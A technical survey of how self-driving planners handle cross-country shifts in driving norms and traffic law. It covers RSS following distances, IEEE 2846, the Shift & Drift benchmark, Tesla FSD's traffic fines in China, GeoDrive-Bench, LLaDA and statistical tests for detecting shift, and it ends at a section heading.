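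Such a gap doesn't stay empty in traffic where others fill much shorter ones. Suppose a rider moves in 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed. The distance is now unsafe, so after its response time the ego vehicle has to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it holds its speed during the response time, it brakes for about one second and slows from 10 to 6.1 m/s. The gap ahead then grows, and another rider can enter. With these settings, the ego vehicle can match the traffic's speed only up to 3.7 m/s (13 km/h) if the gap ahead never exceeds 10 metres.

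RSS can also keep a stationary car from setting off, because the car may not start while the gap ahead is unsafe. With both vehicles stationary, the same settings require a gap of 2.6 metres. In Chennai, the median gaps at a standstill were 1.32 metres for cars and 0.55 metres for two-wheelers. If the vehicle ahead moves off and a motorcycle takes its place, the car has to wait again.

Under RSS, the ego vehicle is not responsible if this repeated braking leads to a rear-end crash, because the follower must keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a duty to speed up for a car approaching from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. RSS leaves out the first duty, so each pair of vehicles can be checked separately. But a planner can follow RSS perfectly and still provoke crashes in traffic with short gaps.

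### The cost of shorter distances

Each parameter can reduce the safe distance. The table changes them one at a time in the worked example.

| Change | Safe distance (m) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Response time from 1 s to 0.5 s | 15.7 | The sensors and software must always respond this quickly |
| Acceleration while responding from 3 to 0 m/s² | 16.3 | The car must not speed up near this distance, so it closes gaps more slowly |
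| Own braking from 4 to 6 m/s² | 19.3 | Passengers and the driver behind face harder stops, and a wet road may not allow them |
| Lead car's braking from 8 to 6 m/s² | 24.3 | The guarantee fails if the lead car brakes harder than 6 m/s² |

All four changes together reduce the distance to 5 metres, close to the median motorcycle gap. If the lead car then braked at 8 m/s² after all, the ego vehicle would need 7.1 metres and would hit it.

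Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the parameters. They warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. If a car assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving vehicle as stationary, and the distance in the example would rise to 32.6 metres. Weast regards a "safe distance" as partly cultural and proposes adjusting the parameters to local expectations.

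Adjusting the formula to local driving can shorten the following distance only so far, because just one of its four parameters, the lead car's braking, describes another driver's behaviour. The other three describe what the ego vehicle does, and its brakes are the same in any country. Even if local drivers never braked harder than 4 m/s², the safe distance would still be 20.1 metres. Drivers in Chennai must be relying on something the formula leaves out, such as looking past the vehicle ahead, steering around it, or accepting more risk.

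Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, used recordings from Shanghai to simulate 6,146 motorway car-following scenarios, including 223 near-crashes. They considered the original RSS overly conservative, so they replaced the maximum acceleration a with the car's most recent positive acceleration and added a standstill gap. At a steady speed, the replacement reduces the distance in the worked example to 16.3 metres before the standstill gap is added. The modified version gave higher average speeds and shorter gaps, but also some unstable acceleration. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near-crashes.

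Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, replaced the human driver with an RSS-controlled car in 200 dangerous cut-ins. The average time to collision, meaning the time until the vehicles would collide at their current speeds, was 2.86 seconds longer than with the human drivers and 0.94 seconds longer than with the same cruise control without RSS. So RSS can help when someone cuts in sharply, even if it is too cautious in ordinary traffic. But time to collision with the vehicle ahead does not measure the risk to the driver behind.

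### Assumptions about other road users in IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE issued IEEE 2846, a standard that applies to models such as RSS. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a set of common driving situations. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

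The assumptions are limits on movement. When the ego vehicle follows another road user, for example, the standard calls for an assumed maximum on how hard that road user brakes:

β(t) ≤ β_max.

Other situations have limits on speed, acceleration, direction of travel or response time. The junction scenarios also allow for people who violate the right of way or give it up. The overview gives these limits as symbols, without numerical values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives such limits from recordings. IEEE's working group has since issued a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find and validate the values.

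The pedestrian speed a planner assumes strongly affects how cautious the car is. IEEE's overview lists published pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s for walking to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running. A pedestrian 10 metres from the car's path would reach it in 6.7 seconds at the lower speed and 0.8 seconds at the higher one. A planner that assumed the higher speed would have to slow down for people standing well away from the kerb.

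IEEE expects a model to support regional differences in behaviour and to consider human violations of traffic rules. But its definition of foreseeable behaviour can make a vehicle freeze more often in dense mixed traffic. If riders regularly travel on the wrong side of the road, that behaviour has a measurable rate, so the developer has to allow for it. More varied behaviour means assuming wider limits on what others may do, and the vehicle then needs larger margins in places where local drivers leave the smallest gaps.

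The limits also cover what others might do, but not how often they do it. A driver who yields and one who refuses can both stay within the same limits on speed and braking, so the yielding rate could fall from 90% to 60% without changing any of the limits. A safety layer with these limits could protect the car when a driver refuses to yield in either country, but it would not help the planner predict when edging forward is likely to work. IEEE excludes prediction and perception errors from the standard's scope and states that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

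### The Shift & Drift benchmark

*Shift & Drift*, by Canevaro and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, tests different types of planner on zero-shot transfer, meaning in cities absent from their training data. The researchers converted drone recordings into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. In each scenario, the planner takes the place of one recorded car for 15 seconds.

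Drone recordings make the simulation more reliable because they miss few road users. In a simulation built from a car's recordings, a planner that leaves the car's original path may reach an area that the car's sensors could not observe. The simulator would treat that area as empty even if a cyclist was there.

The score combines safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort, and a serious safety violation sets it to zero for that scenario. The score for the recorded human drives fell from about 90 to 65 under nuPlan's default thresholds, so the team relaxed the thresholds.

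| Threshold | nuPlan default | *Shift & Drift* |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Distance outside the drivable area (m) | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Distance against the traffic before a penalty (m) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Distance against the traffic that counts as a violation (m) | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Hardest comfortable braking (m/s²) | 4.05 | 6.0 |
| Strongest comfortable acceleration (m/s²) | 2.40 | 4.0 |
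| Greatest comfortable jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (m/s³) | 4.13 | 6.0 |

The new braking threshold is above 5 m/s², the level at which a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre, according to IEEE's overview. A planner could therefore brake hard enough to surprise the driver behind without losing points for comfort. Being hit from behind may not lower the score either, because the score counts only collisions that are the planner's fault. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the simulator, notes that replayed vehicles can run into the ego vehicle because they do not react to it.

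The next table gives results with replayed traffic. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the human driver's.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan validation score | Score in all new cities | Munich | San Francisco | Scenarios without at-fault collision (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | – | 96.39 | 90.71 | 90.00 | 93.97 | 100.00 | 99.13 |
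| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 86.47 | 89.25 | 83.29 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 77.77 | 89.25 | 50.21 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 36.80 | 78.93 | 48.65 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 59.53 | 88.98 | 39.14 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 40.28 | 86.04 | 36.22 |

Four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other on the usual validation set, but they were as much as 36 points apart in the new cities. CaRL and PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in the same share of scenarios, but CaRL covered two-thirds more of the route.

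Canevaro and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners fail by making too little progress, whereas imitation planners are more likely to fail dangerously. This fits the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and one imitation planner, the Diffusion Planner, which caused a collision in 21% of scenarios. It fits the other two imitation planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, less well. They covered less than a fifth of the human's distance in nearly half of the scenarios, compared with a third of scenarios for PDM-Closed.

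PLUTO also did better when the other vehicles were controlled by a car-following formula instead of being replayed from recordings. On the same roads, its score rose from 36.74 to 63.03 and its progress from 39% to 61%. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the simulated drivers left more room than the recorded ones. CaRL's score hardly changed, falling from 72.57 to 70.27. Because replayed vehicles cannot react at all, the comparison does not isolate the effect of driving norms, but it shows that a planner's progress can depend strongly on how others drive.

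#### Small steering and speed errors

Another part of the benchmark tests how well planners recover from small errors. Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the steering and acceleration commands in two ways. One disturbance changed independently at every time step, so successive errors partly cancelled out. The other persisted for about half a second at a time, like a crosswind.

At the highest setting, the independent disturbance reduced the Diffusion Planner's validation score from 89.87 to 63.40, and the persistent one reduced it to 52.90. The equations imply that the persistent disturbance was typically half as large, so its duration probably explains the larger drop. In one example, the Diffusion Planner drifted for several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the lane centre. CaRL's average score under the persistent disturbance was still 87.08. These results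 are consistent with the theory of compounding error, since CaRL's training had included recovering from its own mistakes.

The disturbances also lowered scores in the new cities, but by less. The persistent disturbance lowered the Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on the validation set and by about 7 in the new cities. Scores in many of the new scenarios may already have been too low to fall much further.

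#### Limits of the comparison

CaRL was trained with a reward that covered progress, safety and comfort, much like the benchmark score, which may have given it an advantage over planners trained to imitate people. This can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed is also designed around goals similar to the score and did much worse. CaRL was also trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. The benchmark includes only one reinforcement-learning planner and one rule-based planner, too few to establish how well either type generally transfers.

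The overall scores depend heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplied 41% of the scenarios. PLUTO scored only 11.94 there. If each city counted equally, PLUTO would average 46.9 and the Diffusion Planner 33.1, although their overall scores are nearly the same. CaRL has a large overall lead, but in Munich it was less than one point ahead of PDM-Closed.

San Francisco offers a rough check on the effect of changing country, since most of the training cities were American. CaRL and PDM-Closed had their best scores there, as expected if German roads or driving habits caused some of their difficulty. But the Diffusion Planner scored lower in San Francisco (36.80) than in Sindelfingen (49.16), losing more than 50 points even in an American city. Road layout and the number of pedestrians and cyclists probably account for much of such losses, and the benchmark does not separate their effects from those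 of driving norms.

### Closed-loop tests in dense mixed traffic

German city centres can be crowded with pedestrians and cyclists, but they don't have the dense mixed traffic recorded in Chennai or Delhi. There appears to be no published closed-loop test of a planner on recordings of Indian traffic or similar traffic elsewhere.

The nearest equivalent is a simulation study, *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021), which tested a planner called LeTS-Drive among cars, motorcycles and buses on crowded urban roads without traffic regulation. LeTS-Drive searches through possible sequences of actions and other road users' responses, using a neural network to guide the search towards promising ones. The search results are then used to train the network further. LeTS-Drive did better than either planning or learning alone.

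This suggests that a planner can handle dense traffic better by considering how others might respond to its actions. It is unclear whether real riders in Indian cities respond like the simulated ones. The drone recordings from Chennai and Delhi could provide starting scenes for a test, as recordings from Germany did for Canevaro and colleagues. But if the test only replayed the recorded riders, they would never steer around a car that edged forward. A planner that crossed as local drivers do would therefore collide with them, and one that froze would appear safer.

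## Traffic law: wrong rules, and rules that nobody follows

A planner can break the law abroad because it follows the rules of the country its training data came from. It can also obey the local law and come into conflict with drivers who don't. Both problems are norm shifts. A developer can read a country's traffic code before the first drive there, but has to watch local drivers to find out how closely they follow it.

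### Differences in written law

Countries differ in which side of the road they drive on, but also in less obvious rules, such as whether drivers may turn on a red light. According to *GeoDrive-Bench*, drivers may generally turn right on red in China and the United States but not in Japan, the United Kingdom or Singapore. The last three countries drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the equivalent of the American manoeuvre is a left turn. An American planner simply mirrored for London would turn left on red, which British law also forbids. Rules can vary even within a country. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* that right turns on red are allowed in San Francisco but not in New York City.

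At a roundabout, the law may give priority to vehicles already on it or to those entering, and a planner with the wrong rule will pull out in front of a driver who doesn't expect to brake. A bus lane may be open to cars at 11:00 and closed at 17:00, so the planner also needs the time of day and the text of the sign as input.

An imitation planner has no separate record of the law. If 5% of the recorded drivers used a bus lane, the recordings alone don't show whether they were breaking the rule or driving outside the restricted hours. Engineers can instead write traffic rules as logical formulas and check each plan against them. Li and colleagues consider this impractical for a whole traffic code because it has so many rules and exceptions, and because engineers would have to repeat the work for every new region.

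### Tesla's driver assistance in China

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called bus lanes one of the biggest challenges for FSD in China. Cars may use them only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic ticket.

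Musk also said that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad, while the US government would not let it train in China. So Tesla used videos of Chinese streets from the internet. Such videos can show the streets, but they usually lack the steering and speed records that come with footage from a company's own cars.

Tesla announced the release on 25 February 2025. Shine's *Tesla rolls out advanced self-driving functions in China* (2025) describes an update with assisted driving on city streets and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Fan's *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China* (2025) reports that customers had paid 64,000 yuan (about $8,800) for the package. Rani (2025), relaying a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source who said the Chinese version was less advanced than the American one because it had been trained too little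 on Chinese roads and traffic rules.

Reports of fines followed within a day. Shine's *One night in Beijing* describes a video in which the car blogger Chen Zhen said he had received seven fines on one night drive. The car had used bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and gone straight on from turning lanes. Electrek also reports owners' livestreams and complaints about bicycle lanes. These are drivers' own accounts, so they can't show how often the system broke the law.

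Shine reports on a comparison by the car review platform Dongchedi in which a Tesla Model Y had 34 violations and 24 driver interventions, a Li Auto L7 had 14 and 9, and an AITO M9 had 14 and 12. The article gives no distance, route or number of runs, so these counts can't be converted into rates. They do suggest that the Tesla had more trouble with local rules than the two cars developed for the Chinese market.

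The bicycle-lane errors may partly come from applying the source country's law. In California, a driver turning right across a bicycle lane has to merge into it before the turn. A planner that did this in Beijing would incur fines for a maneuver that California law requires. But misread lane markings could lead to the same fines, and the published accounts don't separate the two causes.

Chen noted that the driver was still responsible for the car at Level 2, so the owner was responsible for the fines. When Tesla announced a free trial in March, it told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert, according to Caixin's *Tesla Offers Free Trial of ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2025). The trial was meant to run from 17 March to 16 April, but The Standard's *Tesla halts driving assistance software trial in China pending approval* (2025) reports that Tesla had paused it by 24 March and said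 it would release the feature after completing regulatory approval.

#### Data limits and local training

Tesla had about two million cars in China in 2025 but could not train FSD on their data because of the country's data laws, The Standard reports. Guidelines issued in early 2026 set out the conditions for exporting automotive data. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026), a company must pass a security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and letting someone abroad view data stored in China also counts as a transfer. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) lists street imagery, radar data and location tracks from connected vehicles and roadside equipment among the data covered. A developer would need much the same data to train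 a model on local driving.

Tesla responded by training its driving models in China. Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle* reports that Tesla vice president Grace Tao confirmed the training centre in February 2026 and said that the company's assisted-driving data did not need to leave China. Tesla had stored data in Shanghai since 2021. Tao did not disclose the centre's computing power.

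In May 2026, Tesla listed China among the markets where supervised FSD was available, and Engadget's *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to China* (2026) reported this as a launch. But according to a Reuters report of 4 December, carried in The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*, Tesla's offering was limited to highways until that day, when the company began sending selected cars an update that also handles city junctions, pedestrians and cyclists.

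TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) adds that drivers must supervise the system continuously and take over at motorway toll stations. It cautions that the rollout does not prove that Tesla has the broader approval Musk hoped for. In Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*, Tesla warns that the system may misread traffic lights and road signs. None of these reports counts violations with the new version, so it is unclear whether local training has corrected the bus-lane and bicycle-lane errors.

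### GeoDrive-Bench

*GeoDrive-Bench*, published in June 2026, tests whether vision-language models can work out which country's rules apply. It contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions on scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from number plates, signs, markings and vehicles, then choose the answer that fits the local rule.

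The researchers started with about 17,000 candidate questions. To check that each question depended on local law, they kept the scene fixed and substituted the other countries' rules. This step and basic quality checks left about 5,800 questions. Experts reviewed a 10% sample, and the team adjusted an automatic checker until it agreed with the experts 91% of the time. They then used the checker to filter the rest.

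Seven openly available models scored between 42.2% and 61.0% when given only the scene and the question. When also given the relevant rule, they scored between 57.1% and 77.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step was less useful and lowered the scores of five of the seven. The table shows the two models that the team then trained further.

| Model | Scene and question only (%) | With the relevant rule (%) | After training, without the rule (%) |
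|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.9 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 77.2 | 77.3 |

Scores differ widely between countries, which averages don't show. On perception questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. Supplying the rule raised the Japanese score to 82.4%, so the model could often detect the relevant features, such as Japan's triangular stop sign, but needed the rule to interpret them.

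Three models also scored higher with the rule text but no image (65% to 66%) than with the image but no rule (59% to 61%). High scores are weak evidence that a model has understood the scene, because it can do well on some questions by choosing a cautious action such as slowing down, and the rule may reveal much of the answer.

#### Teaching the rules

The training method, DriveOPD, uses two copies of one model. The teacher receives the scene x, the question q and the country's rules r. The student receives only x and q. The student writes an answer, and training makes its probabilities at each step more like the teacher's by reducing

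KL( π(· | x, q, r) ‖ π(· | x, q) ),

where π gives a model's probabilities for its possible outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Suppose that the rule leads the teacher to give "wait" a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 40%. With one alternative action, the divergence is 0.55. It falls to 0.01 once the student reaches 85%.

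The researchers replaced country names in the rules with "this country" so that the teacher could not just pass on a label. To match the teacher in all six countries, the student has to connect each set of rules with visible cues.

Training covered the same six countries as the test, so the scores don't show how well the method would work in a seventh country. Training also had little effect on some questions. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy only from 26.7% to 28.1% on questions where the model had to identify Japan and recall a rule that the scene might not show.

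Supplying the rule lowered accuracy on planning questions for India in four of the seven original models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 76.2% to 53.6%. The correct answers come from a handbook of written rules and expected actions, so these drops aren't evidence that Indian drivers ignore the rules. A model could therefore answer every question correctly without having learned how many drivers stop at a red light. The researchers also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not test how a car would drive.

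### LLaDA and the local driver's handbook

Li and colleagues propose LLaDA, a method that revises a driving plan without changing the planner that produced it. Its text inputs are the plan, a description of the scene, any unexpected event and the local driver's handbook. The language model GPT-4 first picks one or two keywords from the plan and the event. A simple search then finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 uses these paragraphs to write a new plan.

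In one example, a car in New York City plans to turn right on red, and the cross traffic honks at it. LLaDA finds the city's rule against this and changes the plan to wait for a green light. A planner that accepts written instructions can then compute a new path.

Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-Driver, a planner they trained on recordings from Singapore and ran on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's instructions, the planned path was on average 0.62 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, down from 0.63, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. These are tiny gains in an open-loop test. The test also did not count violations, so it provides little evidence of whether the revised plans were more lawful.

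In a survey, 24 people who were shown the relevant law judged LLaDA's advice in eight situations. They rated it very or extremely helpful in 82.8% of answers, but said that it strictly followed the law in only 70.3%. Another check found no dangerous advice in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians crossing, although safe advice in these situations hardly varies between countries.

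In one published example, LLaDA's instruction for a driver on a German motorway is to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind. This is plausible, and it is the American rule, but it can be wrong in Germany. When traffic there is slow or stationary, drivers in the leftmost lane must move left and the others right, so that a corridor opens between them.

Li and colleagues concede that LLaDA is too slow to run continuously in a car and depends on accurate scene descriptions. They do not discuss a further limit, which is that the method does not observe the drivers around the car. The handbook may include the rule that drivers must give way at a crossing, but not the share of drivers who do. GPT-4's training data may cover some local habits, but not necessarily the ones the car encounters. If riders honk to announce that they are overtaking, a paragraph on the lawful use of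 the horn won't help the planner predict the manoeuvre.

### Whether to break a rule as local drivers do

A car can allow for other drivers breaking a rule without breaking it itself. For example, it can obey every red light and still pause at a green one because drivers in that city often run reds. Similarly, IEEE 2846, discussed earlier, calls for developers to consider human violations but does not call for the car to commit any. A car can also resolve many conflicts between law and custom lawfully, such as by taking a route that avoids a difficult turn. The remaining dispute is about situations where obeying the law leaves the car unable to move or makes it a hazard.

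The safety argument for following custom is that other people can anticipate it. Li and colleagues warn that failing to adapt to local norms can make a vehicle unpredictable and unsafe. Suppose that traffic moves at 65 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, with 20 vehicles per kilometre. Over 10 kilometres, a car that keeps to the limit takes 12 minutes, and the number of vehicles that overtake it is

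20 · (65 − 50) · 0.2 = 60.

At 60 km/h, only about 17 would overtake it, which benefits the drivers around it because each overtaking manoeuvre is a chance for a collision. But the car also has 44% more kinetic energy than at 50 km/h and needs 44% more distance to brake, which makes it more dangerous to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Breaking a rule safely also takes local knowledge that a planner trained elsewhere lacks. Drivers who cross a junction on red may look for cues that the planner has never learned, and if it copies only the crossing, it will take the risk without their precautions. This lack of knowledge matters less for a manoeuvre at walking pace with a clear view, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

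Liability gives developers a reason to make their cars obey the law. A human driver who breaks a rule decides for one car in one place, but a developer who programs the same violation decides in advance for every car, and after a crash the code would be evidence that the violation was deliberate. Obeying the law does not remove the developer's problem, since a court could still ask why a car stopped where a collision was likely. With driver assistance, the driver can also be held responsible for the software's choices. On Chen's drive in Beijing, the software selected the lanes, but Chen was responsible for the fines.

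Fairness can be a reason to follow a traffic rule or to break it. A car that uses a bicycle lane to pass a queue saves its passengers time but shifts danger to cyclists, who have not agreed to it. But a car that waits indefinitely for a lawful gap may delay a bus full of people behind it. Other drivers may also exploit a car that always gives way. In the earlier junction game, a driver gained by going first if the chance that the other would wait was above 80%. If human drivers wait 60% of the time and automated cars always wait, that chance exceeds 80% once more than half of the traffic is automated. Drivers who can recognise an automated car can exploit it even when few cars are automated.

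A workable compromise is for the car to obey the law by default, with narrow exceptions such as avoiding a collision or slowly passing an obstruction when the way is clear. Where the traffic code does not already permit these exceptions, it would be better for lawmakers to write them than for each company to decide how much lawbreaking is normal. The exceptions should not cover routine speeding or running red lights, because the people most at risk are often outside the car. Some cars that follow these rules would get stuck in dense mixed traffic, and a developer may have to keep them off those roads.

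### From lax to strict enforcement

When a planner moves in the opposite direction, from lax to strict enforcement, violations it learned in the source country can lead to fines. Suppose that 30% of recorded drivers in the source country illegally enter a bus lane to pass a queue because they are rarely fined. An imitation planner that copies this rate will enter the lane in 30 of every 100 queues. If cameras in the target country record 90% of violations, those 100 queues produce 27 tickets. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same result if the reward counts progress and collisions but not fines.

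A planner that learned to cross late on amber or early red can also endanger other people. This behavior relies on others being cautious, as they were in the source country. People may be much less cautious in a target country where drivers nearly always stop, and pedestrians there may step out on green without looking.

The automatic bus-lane tickets that Musk described show how quickly strict enforcement penalises such mistakes. The tickets are not evidence that Tesla's American recordings included illegal driving, because a planner that never learned the lane's hours would get the same tickets.

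A developer can remove illegal manoeuvres from the training data, but has to judge them by the target country's law, because some habits that are legal in the source country may be illegal there. Checking each plan against local rules before the car carries it out is more direct, and works well for keeping the car out of a closed bus lane if the map and the lane's hours are correct. Tickets can also help the developer find errors, since each one records a time, a place and a rule. With driver assistance, however, the ticket goes to the car's owner, and the developer may never hear of it.

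## Tests that can detect the shift before deployment

The table lists five tests, from cheapest to most expensive, that a developer can use to look for a distribution shift before the car carries passengers. The planner affects real traffic only in the test with a safety driver. The reasons to stop a launch are examples, since no published standard appears to set them for a move between countries.

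| Test | What goes in | What it measures | What would stop the launch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing local recordings with the training data | Recordings from both countries | Differences in scenes and behaviour | A much lower yielding rate than in the training data | Whether the planner can cope with the differences |
| Testing on a held-out country | A model trained without that country's data, and labelled recordings from there | Errors compared with those of a locally trained model | Many more complete failures than the local model | How people respond to the car |
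| Shadow mode | The full software, running on a car that a local person drives | Wrong forecasts, and plans that differ from what the driver did | Forecasts of yielding that are regularly wrong | What would have happened if the car had followed its plan |
| Simulation with locally fitted road users | The planner, local road layouts and models of local road users | Collisions, progress and waiting times | Collisions or blocked junctions at the local yielding rate | Behaviour that the simulated road users lack |
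| Driving with a safety driver | The car, a trained driver and a few chosen routes | Interventions, near misses and other people's reactions | Repeated interventions in the same manoeuvre | Rare crashes |

### Comparing local recordings with the training data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several such tests. In one, a classifier learns to tell source data from target data. The developer splits each country's data in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and tests it on the second. If the classifier can find no difference between the countries, its accuracy will be about 50%.

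With 100 test examples, 59 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level, because a classifier that only guessed would get at least 59 right less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 examples, 527 would be enough. A large dataset can therefore give a significant result for a difference too small to affect driving.

For a single variable, such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between the cumulative distributions in the two countries. Suppose the distributions differ most at one second, with 30% of gaps in the source country and 75% in the target country shorter than that. The difference is 45 percentage points. With 50 gaps from each country, a difference above about 27 points is significant at the 5% level.

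For categories, such as yielding and refusing, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed counts O with the counts E expected if both countries had the same rate:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

If 27 of 30 drivers yield in the source country and 18 of 30 in the target country, the shared rate of 75% would give 22.5 yields and 7.5 refusals in each. The chi-squared statistic takes the squared difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds the results. Here it is 0.9 + 0.9 + 2.7 + 2.7 = 7.2, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A developer who tests many measures at once needs a stricter threshold, because some will differ by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of measures, so each of ten measures would be tested at 0.5%.

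Images contain too many pixels to compare one at a time. Rabanser and colleagues detected shift best by running a classifier already trained on the source data on both source and new images, then comparing its outputs. They used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, with mostly artificial changes, so the ranking of methods may not hold for street scenes. A driving developer could similarly compare the outputs of the perception or prediction module on data from the two countries.

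#### Why images are not enough

A classifier could probably separate street images from two countries almost perfectly by their number plates, shop signs or the side of the road cars drive on, but this wouldn't show whether the planner will fail. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of a planner, each tuned to a different area. A set of 38 scene features separated the four areas perfectly but did not help to choose the best version for a new place. A test on images can also miss a shift in driver behaviour, such as when two cities look alike but their drivers yield at different rates.

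The developer should therefore run the same tests on behaviour: following gaps, sideways distance when overtaking, speeds past waiting pedestrians, and how often drivers yield. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) provides one way to prepare such data. It scores how well each driver in the Waymo recordings keeps a safe distance and obeys the speed limit, and its method also works on recordings from other countries. It gives the spread of scores across drivers as well as the average, which alone could hide a small group who follow very closely.

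Comparisons of behaviour also need similar encounters, because the mix of vehicles can change an average even when each group behaves the same way, as with the gaps drivers leave to the vehicle ahead in Chennai and Delhi. Suppose 90% of car drivers and 50% of motorcyclists yield in both countries. If the share of encounters with cars drops from 90% to 30% and the rest are with motorcycles, the overall yielding rate falls from 86% to 62%. The developer can avoid mistaking this for a change in behaviour by comparing cars with cars and motorcycles with motorcycles, at similar speeds and distances.

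*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers formal tests that separate a change in p(x) from a change in p(y|x) and measure both on comparable scales. Testing for a change in p(y|x) requires the outcome of each encounter. Driving recordings usually show that outcome a few seconds later, but someone has to define what counts as yielding.

Not every detectable shift does harm. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest correctly labelling the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then measuring the original model's accuracy on them. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a method that needs no target labels. It trains further classifiers to disagree with the original model on target data, within set limits, and repeats the procedure on unseen source data for comparison. Much more disagreement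 on the target data suggests that the model's answers there are poorly supported by its training. But this method tests for harmful input shift, so it could miss a change in yielding at familiar-looking junctions.

#### How many encounters a comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the yielding rates in the two countries. A standard approximation for the number of encounters needed in each country is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

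The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, the probability of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 90% and 60%,

n = 7.85 · (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 29.

A car that meets 20 suitable merges an hour can record 29 in about an hour and a half. If the developer already knows the rate in the source country from thousands of encounters, about 12 encounters in the target country are enough. Smaller differences take far longer to detect, since telling 90% from 80% takes about 197 encounters per country and telling 90% from 85% takes about 683.

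The formula assumes the encounters are independent, but ten merges on one drive share the same traffic, weather and driver. Poh and colleagues allowed for this in their benchmark study by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes to calculate uncertainty. With ten merges per drive and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 · 0.1 = 1.9, from 29 to about 55. The developer should also spread the drives over different districts and times of day, because results from 55 merges at one junction mostly reflect the conditions there.

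### What ISO 34503 leaves out

A developer also needs to decide which local conditions to record. ISO 34503, a standard published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. It divides the conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, which include traffic density and the types of road user.

Like most ODD entries, these describe the scene but not how people act in it, so cities with very different yielding rates could fit the same description. A developer could limit the ODD to a named country, which would keep the system out of untested places but would not identify what is different there.

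A developer could add entries for behaviour, such as "at least 80% of oncoming drivers yield to a turning car" or "the median following gap is at least one second". The developer would have to define each behaviour, specify a place and time of day, and measure again after changes in enforcement. The place and time matter because yielding may differ between a quiet street and a bus station at rush hour. A car arriving at a junction could not check such an entry, because a yielding rate, unlike rain or darkness, cannot be observed immediately.

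### Testing on a held-out country

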